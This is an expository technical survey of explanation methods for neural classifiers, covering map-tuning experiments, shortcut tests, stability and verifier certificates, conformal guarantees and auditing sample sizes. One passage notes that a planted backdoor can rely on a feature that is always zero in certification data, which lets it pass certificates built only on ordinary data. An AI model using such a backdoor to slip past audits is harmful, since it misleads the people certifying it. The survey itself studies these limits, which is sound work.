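When a map changes, the model may be using different evidence, or only the explanation may have changed. A two-pixel example can show both cases. Let $x_1$ lie inside the mask and $x_2$ outside it, and let the explainer be the plain gradient. The original model is $f = x_1$, so the gradient scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the mass accuracy is 1.

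Suppose $x_2$ is black, with a value of 0, in every X-ray. The model $x_1 + 9x_2$ then gives the same output as the original on every X-ray, but its scores are 1 and 9, and its mass accuracy is 0.1. As before, only $x_1$ affects the prediction on a real image.

Suppose instead that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, like the two columns of the duplicate blood test. The model $x_2$ then has a mass accuracy of 0, and this time it does use the other pixel.

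$R$ is large in both cases, and both kinds of change may occur together in a real network. Painting $x_2$ black distinguishes them here, because it leaves the output of the model $x_1 + 9x_2$ unchanged but reduces the output of the model $x_2$ to zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would also help, because it would still give $x_2$ a score of zero in the model $x_1 + 9x_2$, showing that only the gradient map had changed.

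Baniecki and colleagues did not run such checks on their tuned models, and no other group seems to have published a replication by December 2026. Most later studies have tuned models in only one direction. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, for example, trains networks to concentrate their heatmaps on the lungs. It reports better classification and cleaner maps, and takes the overall results as a sign of better interpretability and reliability. Tuning the same networks away from the lungs would show whether the cleaner maps are linked to the better classification. Several later studies do, however, include tests that could be applied to a pair of models tuned in opposite directions.

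### Testing the model on parts of the image

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They also added a shortcut that often matched the correct answer: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. They then tested each network on images that contained only the garment and on images that contained only the shortcut. The difference in accuracy shows which of the two the network relies on:

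$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

Changing a network's gradient maps is evidently a weak way to change what the network uses. Some networks were penalized when their gradient maps differed from the outline of the garment. Others had no map penalty but also trained on copies of the images showing only the garment. The map penalties raised mass accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on the cut-out garments raised accuracy on the shortcut images by up to 4.8 points and increased $\Phi$ more reliably, although it improved the maps less. All results are medians over several random seeds.

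Researchers could report the same measure alongside $R$, calculating $\Phi$ for both the model tuned toward the masks and the model tuned away. If $R$ is large and $\Phi$ hardly differs between the two models, the tuning mainly changed the maps. On X-rays, such cut-outs would be unfamiliar to the model, as in deletion tests. Dembinsky and colleagues had the advantage of assembling their own pictures, but their cut-outs did not work well for the tint, which covers the garment too.

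Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli avoided cut-outs by changing the shortcut. In one of their experiments, networks had to tell three dog breeds apart, and every training image contained a triangle, square or circle that gave away the breed. The test images had the same shapes, no shapes, or shapes that pointed to the wrong breed. The scores are F1 averaged over the breeds:

| Training | Same shapes | No shapes | Wrong shapes |
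|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| With Grad-CAM maps tuned | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| With gradient maps tuned | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| With LRP maps tuned | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

Tuning the LRP maps made the network ignore the shapes, and its score matches the 0.556 of an ordinary network that never saw any shapes in training. Tuning the Grad-CAM maps barely changed the network's behaviour. The test set has only 201 images, and Bassi and colleagues were testing their own method, but the gaps are too large to be noise. A network can therefore keep relying on a cue after a program has tuned its Grad-CAM maps, so the hit rate of 0.58 in the atelectasis example is no evidence that the tuned DenseNet relies on the collapsed part of the lung.

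### Explainers that played no part in the tuning

If a model really relies on different evidence after tuning, other explainers should show it too. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with a language model that classifies film reviews. They trained it to match words that people had marked, using 15 random seeds for each version. The figures show how well each explainer ranks marked words above unmarked ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

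| Explainer | Ordinary training | Top-layer attention tuned | Attention rollout tuned strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Top-layer attention uses the last layer's weights on each word's position as the explanation. The lower layers have already mixed information from all the words, so the last layer can put its weight on the marked positions while the prediction still depends on unmarked words. Tuning this explainer doubled its score but left most other explainers' scores unchanged.

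Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and ALTI and DecompX also follow each word's contribution through the whole network. When Ferreira and colleagues required the rollout scores to closely match the human marks, the scores from every explainer changed, which suggests that the model had changed which parts of the input it used. The requirement also lowered F1 from 94.4 to 91.1 on new reviews from the same dataset and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon reviews.

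Baniecki and colleagues tuned each architecture separately for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP, so a researcher could run the same test without further training by calculating $R$ for each tuned model with the other explainers. If $R$ is large only for the explainer used in tuning, the tuning probably changed little besides that explainer's maps.

The additional explainers should not be too similar to the tuned one. In the garment experiment, the penalty acted on plain gradient maps. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are built from the same gradients, but less to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. Agreement among three gradient methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient method and LIME.

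### Shuffled masks and faithfulness scores

Even a fixed map can score well on chest X-rays, so a higher alignment score after tuning does not necessarily mean that the maps follow the disease in each patient. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) controlled for a similar effect by tuning one vision transformer to match where people look in pictures and another on the same gaze data assigned to the wrong pictures. The model with the correct pairs matched human gaze better, so its gain did not come only from learning where people look in general. For chest X-rays, calculating $R$ with shuffled masks would show how much of the range comes from typical positions.

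Deletion and insertion tests are less suited to finding out what changed. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier so that flipping or cropping an image would change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Although the training did not use the tumour masks, mass accuracy rose from 11 to 18 percent. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third score that removes whole regions stayed at 0.57. These differences are small and come from one random seed, so they do not establish either a gain or a loss in faithfulness.

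Even reliable faithfulness scores would not show whether tuning had changed the model's reasoning, because a map can be faithful to a model that relies on a shortcut. In one of the garment experiments, a network trained with a combination of penalties and altered images became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the garment. Its maps also highlighted the garment more, but its faithfulness scores fell for all six explainers. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted toward the garment more than the network's behaviour did. They suggest training models toward deliberately implausible masks, which would test tuning away from human annotation, a direction most studies since Baniecki and colleagues have left out.

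## Certificates for the stability of an explanation

A certificate bounds how much an explanation, or the prediction it supports, can change. The bound is either proven or holds with a stated probability. Tuning a model can show that its explanations change, but not the maximum possible change. The Hessian bound on gradients is one certificate, but it is too loose for deep networks. The ranking tests for LIME and SHAP also provide certificates, but these cover only sampling error.

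Sarpong and Commey list it as an open question whether anyone can certify that a whole attribution map changes only by a bounded amount under every small change to the input. Wicker and colleagues have made some progress. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), they certify that gradient explanations stay stable when the input or the model's weights change slightly. A certificate over weights comes closest to an upper limit on $R^*$, but equally accurate models can have weights that are far apart, so a certificate for small weight changes may not cover them all.

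Most certificates turn the question around. They keep the explanation fixed and bound how the prediction responds when features outside the explanation change.

### Hard and soft stability

Stability certificates require each feature to be either selected or not, so the user selects, for example, the highest-scoring quarter. Let $\alpha$ be 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest, and let $x \odot \alpha$ be the input with the unselected features set to zero. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, study what happens when some of the unselected features are restored. In their example, a vision transformer correctly classified a photograph of a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP scored highest, but classified it as an axolotl when one more patch was added.

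An explanation is hard-stable with radius $r$ if the predicted class stays the same whichever $r$ or fewer features someone adds. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, introduced soft stability, which measures how often the class stays the same. Let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be the set of all selections that contain $\alpha$ and at most $r$ further features. The stability rate is

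$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)} \big[ f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same class} \big]$$

where every selection in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is equally likely. Hard stability is the case $\tau_r = 1$.

Checking hard stability by brute force is rarely possible. Jin and colleagues divide a photograph into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147. There are 529,544 ways to add at most three of them (including adding none), and about $10^{15}$ ways to add at most ten.

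A high stability rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one of the 147 patches, such as the one showing a tumour on a medical scan, changes the prediction whenever it is present, and the others have no effect. The explanation is then not hard-stable even at radius 1. But its stability rate at radius 3 is 98 percent, because only 10,732 of the 529,544 selections contain that patch.

Both definitions also compare predictions with the model's prediction for the masked input, not the full input. If a model classifies the whole photograph as a turtle but the selected patches as a coral reef, and still predicts "coral reef" after each small addition, the explanation counts as stable. Xue and colleagues call an explanation consistent if the model assigns the masked and full inputs the same class. Checking this takes one extra run of the model.

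### Random masking

Xue and colleagues prove hard stability by changing the model. Their method, multiplicative smoothing (MuS), replaces a classifier $f$ with its average over randomly masked inputs:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s \big[ f(x \odot s) \big], \qquad \Pr(s_i = 1) = \lambda$$

Each feature survives the mask with probability $\lambda$. This limits how much the added features can matter:

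1. Compare an input that has a certain feature with one that lacks it. In a share $1 - \lambda$ of the masks, the mask hides this feature anyway, so $f$ receives the same input in both cases.
2. In the remaining share $\lambda$, the probability of a class can change by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most $\lambda$.
3. By the same argument, adding $k$ features changes the average by at most $k\lambda$.
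4. At worst, the top class loses $k\lambda$ and the runner-up gains $k\lambda$. The prediction holds as long as the gap between them is larger than $2k\lambda$.

With $\tilde f_1$ and $\tilde f_2$ as the two highest class probabilities for the masked input $x \odot \alpha$, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\tilde f_1 - \tilde f_2}{2\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, this gives a radius of 2. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. This limit is four features for $\lambda = 1/8$, two for $1/4$ and one for $1/2$, and the method certifies nothing when $\lambda$ is above $1/2$.

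Xue and colleagues also certify how many unselected features someone can remove from the full image without changing the prediction. These radii tend to be larger, because the model is more confident when most of the image is visible.

The more common kind of smoothing, which adds noise to the input, does not work here. Noise can make an unselected feature nonzero, so information that the explanation left out leaks back into the model.

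An exact average over masks that keep each feature independently would take $2^n$ runs for $n$ features. But the proof does not require this independence, so Xue and colleagues use only 64 masks, built so that each feature is kept in a share $\lambda$ of them. The average is then exact after 64 runs, and the radius has no sampling error.

Smoothing lowers accuracy because the model receives only part of the image at a time, about an eighth when $\lambda = 1/8$. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each $\lambda$, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. The vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost less accuracy, probably because their training already included random masking. The certificate covers only the smoothed model, so a hospital that keeps using the original gets no guarantee.

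The certified radius is probably much smaller than the true one, because the proof assumes that every added feature does the greatest possible damage. Xue and colleagues divided each photograph into 64 patches, so a certificate with $\lambda = 1/8$ covers additions of at most 6 percent of the image. When they searched 250 photographs for additions that changed the prediction, they often found none, even when adding up to half the image, though such a search can miss some.

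### Certification by sampling

Jin and colleagues leave the model as it is. Their algorithm draws $N$ random selections from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$, runs the model on each, and calculates the share $\hat\tau_r$ that keep the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big( |\hat\tau_r - \tau_r| \ge \varepsilon \big) \le 2 e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

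Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the accepted probability of failure, gives the sample size:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ the formula gives 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. If 141 of the 150 keep the prediction, the user can report a stability rate of 0.94, give or take 0.1. Estimates made this way are off by more than 0.1 at most 10 percent of the time.

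The sample size does not depend on the model or the number of features, but greater precision requires many more samples. An error of at most 0.01 requires about 15,000.

A smaller sample is enough for a certificate if every addition in it keeps the prediction. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all additions changed the prediction, the chance of such a clean run would be at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^N$. This is no larger than $\delta$ when

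$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - \varepsilon)}$$

With both values at 0.1, the result is 22 samples. Jin and colleagues present a clean run of 22 as a certificate of hard stability, but it shows only, with 90 percent confidence, that at most 10 percent of additions change the prediction. At radius 3, almost 53,000 additions could still change it. In the example with one decisive patch, 22 samples would come out clean 64 percent of the time. A clean run of 150 lowers the limit from 10 to 1.5 percent, and would happen only 5 percent of the time in that example.

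Each certificate covers one input, one explanation and one radius. If a hospital certifies 1,000 scans with $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee allows up to 100 estimates, on average, to be off by more than $\varepsilon$.

Uniform sampling also gives most of the weight to large additions. At radius 3, 98 percent of the selections add exactly three patches, so an explanation that fails mainly when someone adds a single patch can still score well. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that calculates a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest one.

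### Results on ImageNet and TweetEval

Jin and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets from TweetEval, a collection of tasks such as recognising irony or hate speech. They used a vision transformer and two ResNets for the photographs and RoBERTa for the tweets. They compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based explainer, each selecting a quarter of the features, with a random selection.

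The sampling certificates still gave useful rates at radii where MuS could certify nothing. On tweets, MuS was competitive at small radii, but only with heavy masking ($\lambda = 1/8$). MuS proves that no addition within the radius changes the smoothed model's prediction, while sampling estimates how often additions change the original model's prediction. Despite this difference, Jin and colleagues conclude that their sampling guarantees are stronger.

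On photographs, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based explainers, and all of them beat the random selection. The explainers were harder to tell apart on tweets. MuS certificates hardly distinguished between explainers, perhaps because their radii are so small.

Mild random masking, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, also tended to raise the stability rate. The gain was largest for the ResNets, and the transformers lost little accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured the gain on 200 photographs and 200 longer tweets. They used random selections of features rather than explanations from LIME or SHAP, so the experiment does not show how much those explanations would improve.

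They explain the effect through interactions between features. An effect that requires $k$ particular features together survives masking only if all $k$ do, which has probability $\lambda^k$, so masking weakens interactions more when they involve more features. Let $\gamma$ be how far the output can move before the class changes, and let $Q$ measure the total strength of the effects that added features can have. Jin and colleagues prove that masking raises a lower bound on the stability rate from $1 - Q/\gamma$ to $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$. The theorem keeps $\gamma$ fixed, but masking can also reduce $\gamma$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the rate itself will rise.

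### Explanations proved sufficient by a verifier

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. Researchers use verifiers to find sufficient explanations. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if the class stays the same for every input $\tilde x$ that satisfies

$$\tilde x_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \qquad |\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all other } i$$

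The features outside $S$ can take any value within $\varepsilon$ of the original, whereas the stability certificates only cover switching them on or off. To find a small set, the program starts with all features in $S$ and tries to free them one at a time, removing a feature from $S$ only if the verifier can still prove that the class stays the same.

For example, take three features between 0 and 1, all equal to 1 in the input, and a model with two classes. The predicted class leads the other by

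$$m(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$$

The prediction holds as long as the lead is positive. If a free feature can take any value from 0 to 1, the search goes as follows:

| Feature tried | Features free during the check | Smallest possible lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Drop feature 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 | Keep feature 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | Keep feature 3 |

The explanation is features 2 and 3. If the program starts with feature 3 and works backward, it can drop features 3 and 2, which leaves feature 1 alone as the explanation. Both sets are minimal, because dropping any feature from either breaks the proof. But the first set leaves out feature 1, which has the largest weight, and a user who sees only that set cannot tell.

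*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows the same difference between a minimal set and the smallest set for additive neural networks. Finding the smallest set is harder than checking one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) treats the problem as a search over subsets, where each candidate needs its own proof.

Checking even one set is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The simple search also needs one check per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) reduces the work by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program checks whether the counterexample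 also holds for the original network. If it doesn't, the program splits some merged neurons and tries again.

Bassan and colleagues measured the average time for one explanation:

| Dataset | Original network | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

They also checked explanations from Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling. The sets from Anchors were actually sufficient for 25 percent of the MNIST images, 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and 17 percent of the traffic signs. The sets from SIS were sufficient for 22, 0 and 6 percent. Neither method guarantees sufficiency, but the results show how often a set that looks sufficient in a sample has a counterexample.

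Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many features at once. This requires care. In the three-feature example, the program can free any one feature on its own, but freeing all three allows a lead of −1.5. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much each free feature could help a rival class, and keeps freeing features until the limits together would use up the lead. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, the best earlier method, on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor:

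| Network | VeriX+: features kept | VeriX+: time | FAME: features kept | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

The traffic-sign times are not comparable with those of Bassan and colleagues, who used different networks and hardware.

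FAME is fast partly because it uses approximate limits on the network's output, which are always valid but often too wide. For example, a simple approximation may treat two identical neurons as independent. If each can output anything from 0 to 1, the approximation limits their difference to between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. FAME's sets are therefore sufficient but not always minimal. For the convolutional MNIST network, a final run with an exact verifier reduced the average set from 122 to 114 features, and the whole process took 34 seconds.

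All these networks are small. The largest is ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with two residual blocks, compared with 16 in ResNet50. Exact methods alone cannot handle it, and Boumazouza and colleagues believe that theirs are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

FAME also allowed only small changes, of up to 0.05 in pixel values on MNIST and 0.01 on the traffic signs. If no change of this size can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient, so Boumazouza and colleagues averaged their results only over images where such a change could alter it. A sufficient explanation therefore identifies pixels that, when held fixed, keep the prediction the same under small changes to the other pixels. It may not show which pixels would matter if part of the image were missing.

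### Attributions from verified bounds

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don’t Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, use a verifier to calculate scores instead of a set. For all inputs in a region $B$ around the image, the verifier gives a lower limit $\underline{f}_c$ on the score of the predicted class and an upper limit $\overline{f}_{c'}$ on the score of each rival. Their overlap is

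$$O(B) = \max_{c' \ne c} \overline{f}_{c'}(B) - \underline{f}_c(B)$$

A negative overlap proves that no change within $B$ alters the prediction. The method, EVA, scores a group of pixels $u$ by how much the overlap shrinks when those pixels cannot change:

$$\mathrm{EVA}(u) = O(B) - O(B_u)$$

In the three-feature example, the overlap with exact limits is the negative of the smallest possible lead. It is 1.5 if all features are free, −0.5 if feature 1 is fixed, and 0.5 if feature 2 or 3 is fixed. The scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 1, which match the model's weights and do not depend on the order of the search.

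Fel and colleagues describe EVA as the first explainer guaranteed to cover an entire set of possible changes. For comparison, LIME would need more than $10^{19}$ samples to try every combination of 64 patches. But EVA's guarantee applies to the two overlaps, not to the score, which is the difference between them. The verifier gives an upper limit on each overlap, so the score can be too high or too low. If the true overlaps are 1.0 and 0.8 but the verifier gives 1.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.6 instead of 0.2.

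Better verifiers seem to give better explanations. On MNIST, combining three ways of calculating the limits lowered the average overlap from 4.58, for the crudest of the three, to 1.55, and raised the insertion score from 0.59 to 0.74. With the combination, EVA had the best deletion and insertion scores of nine explainers on MNIST, although such scores are unreliable evidence of faithfulness.

The verifier could not handle a full ImageNet network. For VGG-16, Fel and colleagues estimated the range of each neuron in the second-to-last layer by sampling, and used the verifier only from that layer to the output. Sampling can miss the extremes, so this version loses the guarantee, as they acknowledge. It took about 65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.002 seconds for Grad-CAM++, and its insertion score was barely higher (0.289 versus 0.285).

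### Conformal certificates for future cases

Conformal prediction certifies a procedure for future inputs rather than a single explanation. It requires an error measure and $n$ calibration cases not used in training. The user calculates the error for each case, sorts the errors from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position $\lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th error, and there is at least a 90 percent probability that the error for a new case will not exceed it. The guarantee holds for any model, provided the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

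*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies conformal prediction to explanations, so that users can choose how closely an explanation must reflect the model. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes a joint certificate for predictions and explanations, meant to show under which conditions, such as changing or scarce data, people can trust both.

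Their guarantee assumes that future data are exchangeable with the calibration data or differ only by a bounded covariate shift. Under such a shift, the mix of inputs can change to a limited extent, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. A hospital might meet this assumption if it started seeing more elderly patients, but would not if it changed how it defines a disease. The hospital also needs to know the limit on the shift before it sees the new patients.

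A conformal guarantee holds on average over cases. If 5 percent of patients are children, an explainer can fail for every child and still meet a 90 percent target.

A deeper problem is whether the error measure captures faithfulness. Shakhovska and colleagues define fidelity as

$$F = 1 - D(\varphi_f, \varphi_0)$$

where $\varphi_f$ describes how sensitive the model is to each feature overall, $\varphi_0$ is a reference profile, and $D$ is the distance between them. This measures whether the model has changed. If the reference model relied on laterality markers, a later model that relies on them just as much still gets a perfect score. The definition is useful for monitoring stability, but it does not establish faithfulness.

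In the paper's main theorem, Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can differ greatly in sensitivity yet agree on every certificate based only on the inputs, correct labels and predictions from the certification data. Such certificates include accuracy and conformal coverage. The proof adds a feature that is always zero in these data. For example, the models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 9x_2$ make the same predictions if $x_2$ is black in every X-ray. Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that models in use typically contain such a feature, but a deliberately planted backdoor can work this way.

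They conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor's interface alone is not enough for certification. This follows only if the tester is limited to ordinary data. A tester who thinks to make $x_2$ brighter and run the model again will see the difference without access to the weights.

A soft-stability test would also miss the difference because it hides pixels by setting them to zero. Since $x_2$ is already zero, both models have the same stability rate for every explanation. A verifier could detect the difference if, for example, the image is entirely black, each pixel can rise by up to 0.1, and the class changes when the output exceeds 0.5. The first model's output can reach only 0.1, so the verifier can free both pixels, but the second model's output can reach 1.0, so $x_2$ has to stay in the explanation.

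### What each certificate covers

If a model answers "normal" for every X-ray, any selection of pixels, even a random one, is hard-stable at every radius and has a stability rate of 1. Random masking approaches this extreme as $\lambda$ goes to zero, because the model then sees a blank image every time. A stability certificate therefore does not establish faithfulness. A verifier that searches for a minimal set handles the constant model correctly, since it can drop every pixel and return an empty explanation. For other models, a minimal set can still leave out the feature with the most weight, as in the three-feature example.

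| Certificate | What it varies | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking (MuS) | Additions to the selected features, never more than $1/(2\lambda)$ | The smoothed model's class stays the same | The original model, and larger additions |
| 150 random samples | Additions up to a chosen radius | The estimated stability rate is within 0.1 of the true one, with 90% probability | Which additions change the prediction |
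| Clean run of 22 samples | Additions up to a chosen radius | At most 10% of additions change the prediction, with 90% confidence | Whether any addition changes it |
| Sufficient explanation | All features outside the set, by up to $\varepsilon$ | The class stays the same | Larger changes, and other sets that are also sufficient |
| EVA | All pixels, by up to $\varepsilon$ | The overlap between classes is no larger than calculated | Whether the scores are accurate, and networks too large for the verifier |
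| Conformal prediction | The next case, if the assumption about future data holds | A chosen error stays below a threshold in a stated share of cases | Individual patients and small groups, and whether the error measures faithfulness |

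## How much data an outside auditor needs

Certifying an explanation requires running the model on chosen inputs or inspecting its weights. A rejected job applicant can do neither, because she sees only her application, the decision and the explanation, while the company controls the model and the explainer. A company can make its explanations misleading, so she may want an independent check.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how many cases an auditor needs to check explanations without access to the model. Applicants pool the decisions and explanations they received, or a regulator collects them, and the auditor compares each explanation with the decisions on similar applicants.

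### Testing explanations against other decisions

This check works only if an explanation implies something about other inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore define a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around the input $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the decisions of the model $f$ in that region. An Anchors explanation fits this definition directly. Its region is a box such as "income above 40,000 and debt below 5,000", and its rule gives everyone in the box the same decision. Gradient and LIME explanations imply a linear rule in some neighbourhood of the input.

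The local loss is the share of the data in the region for which the rule is wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'} \big[ g_x(x') \ne f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x \big]$$

If 50 of 1,000 applicants fall in the box and the model approved 47 of them, the estimated local loss of the rule "approved" is 0.06. The explainability loss is the share of all inputs whose explanation has a local loss of at least $\gamma$, a threshold the auditor chooses. The average local loss could be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

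The box in this example holds 5 percent of the data. Locality, written $\lambda$, is the smallest share of the data that falls in any explained region. A region containing only $x$ has zero local loss, but its explanation adds nothing to the decision. If the region covered everyone, the simple rule would have to replace the whole model.

### Why one comparison per region is not enough

Suppose the regions are so small that each contains only one other applicant from the sample. Each of Provider A's explanations is wrong for 20 percent of its region. Provider B's explanations are correct throughout the region in 80 percent of cases and wrong throughout it in the other 20 percent. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the explainability loss is 0 for A and 0.2 for B. But the auditor finds a mismatch in 20 percent of the comparisons for both providers, however many explanations she checks.

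With two applicants per region, the auditor can tell the providers apart, because both applicants contradict the explanation in 4 percent of provider A's regions and 20 percent of provider B's.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this idea to cases that remain indistinguishable until the auditor has many points in the same region. They allow her an error of a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon_1$ in the threshold $\gamma$ and an error of $\varepsilon_2$ in the final share. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of the two. For any auditing method and any small locality $\lambda$, they prove that there is a model with Anchors-type explanations for which the audit fails with probability at least 1/3 if the number of points is

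$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon \, \lambda^{1 - c_1 \varepsilon}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and the result requires $\varepsilon < 1/48$ and $\gamma < 1/3$. For small $\varepsilon$ the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grows roughly as one over the locality, because a region with a share $\lambda$ of the data receives, on average, one of every $1/\lambda$ points. The exponent is slightly below 1 because some of the many small regions receive several points early by chance, just as two people in a small group often share a birthday.

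They also give a method that works if the regions are large enough:

1. Split the sample into explanations to test and points to compare them with.
2. For each explanation, find the comparison points in its region, and skip the explanation if there are fewer than $k$.
3. Calculate the share of these points for which the rule is wrong.
4. Report the share of tested explanations for which this error exceeds $\gamma$.

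Up to logarithmic factors, the total sample is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda \gamma^2 \varepsilon_1^2}$$

Suppose the auditor sets $\gamma = 0.2$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, and accepts a 10 percent chance of failure. The proof then requires $k \approx 2{,}000$ points in each region.

### Three concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an example to show how small an accurate explanation's region can be. The data are split equally among three spheres with the same centre and radii just under 1, exactly 1 and just over 1. The model assigns one class to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer spheres. The provider has to explain the decision for a point on the outer sphere using a linear rule, which separates the classes with a plane, and a ball as the region where the rule applies.

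A point on the middle sphere and the point directly outside it on the outer sphere belong to different classes, so the plane has to pass between them to classify both correctly. But the spheres curve, so in a large ball the plane passes between only a few such pairs and gets at least one point wrong in each of the others. In a smaller ball the spheres look flatter, but it also contains less data.

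In $d$ dimensions, the explanation therefore either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. Each extra dimension divides this limit by three. The table shows how many comparison points an auditor needs for regions of different sizes:

| Share of the data in the region | Sample for one point in the region, on average | Sample for 2,000 points in the region, on average |
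|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 20,000 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 200,000 |
| $3^{-9}$ (spheres in 10 dimensions) | 19,683 | 39 million |
| $3^{-19}$ (spheres in 20 dimensions) | 1.2 billion | 2.3 trillion |

The formal guarantee requires about 17 times the numbers in the last column, so that nearly every region receives enough points.

The example is simple but extreme. In 20 dimensions, the middle and outer spheres are less than a millionth of the radius apart, so the classes almost touch. Accurate explanations could cover much more of the data if the classes were further apart. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images are also extremely local, because a SmoothGrad map is specific to its own image and the linear rule it implies would hardly work for another photograph. This is plausible, but they do not measure how local any explainer is on real data.

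### What the bounds cover

The lower bound is a worst case, so a particular explainer with the same locality may be easier to audit. The bound's constants are also small, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the locality of the 20-dimensional spheres, the proof shows that an audit with 84,000 points can fail, but it doesn't show that an audit needs a billion points.

Locality is also a pessimistic measure because it depends on the smallest region. One tiny region among thousands makes $\lambda$ tiny, although it hardly affects the explainability loss. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the average squared error over all inputs. Its results apply to Anchors, where the auditor must estimate the share of each decision in every region. The required sample grows roughly with the number of separate regions, defined as the size of the largest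 set of inputs in which no input lies in another's region. A single tiny region adds at most one to this number. Many small, separate regions still require a large sample, which supports the earlier negative result.

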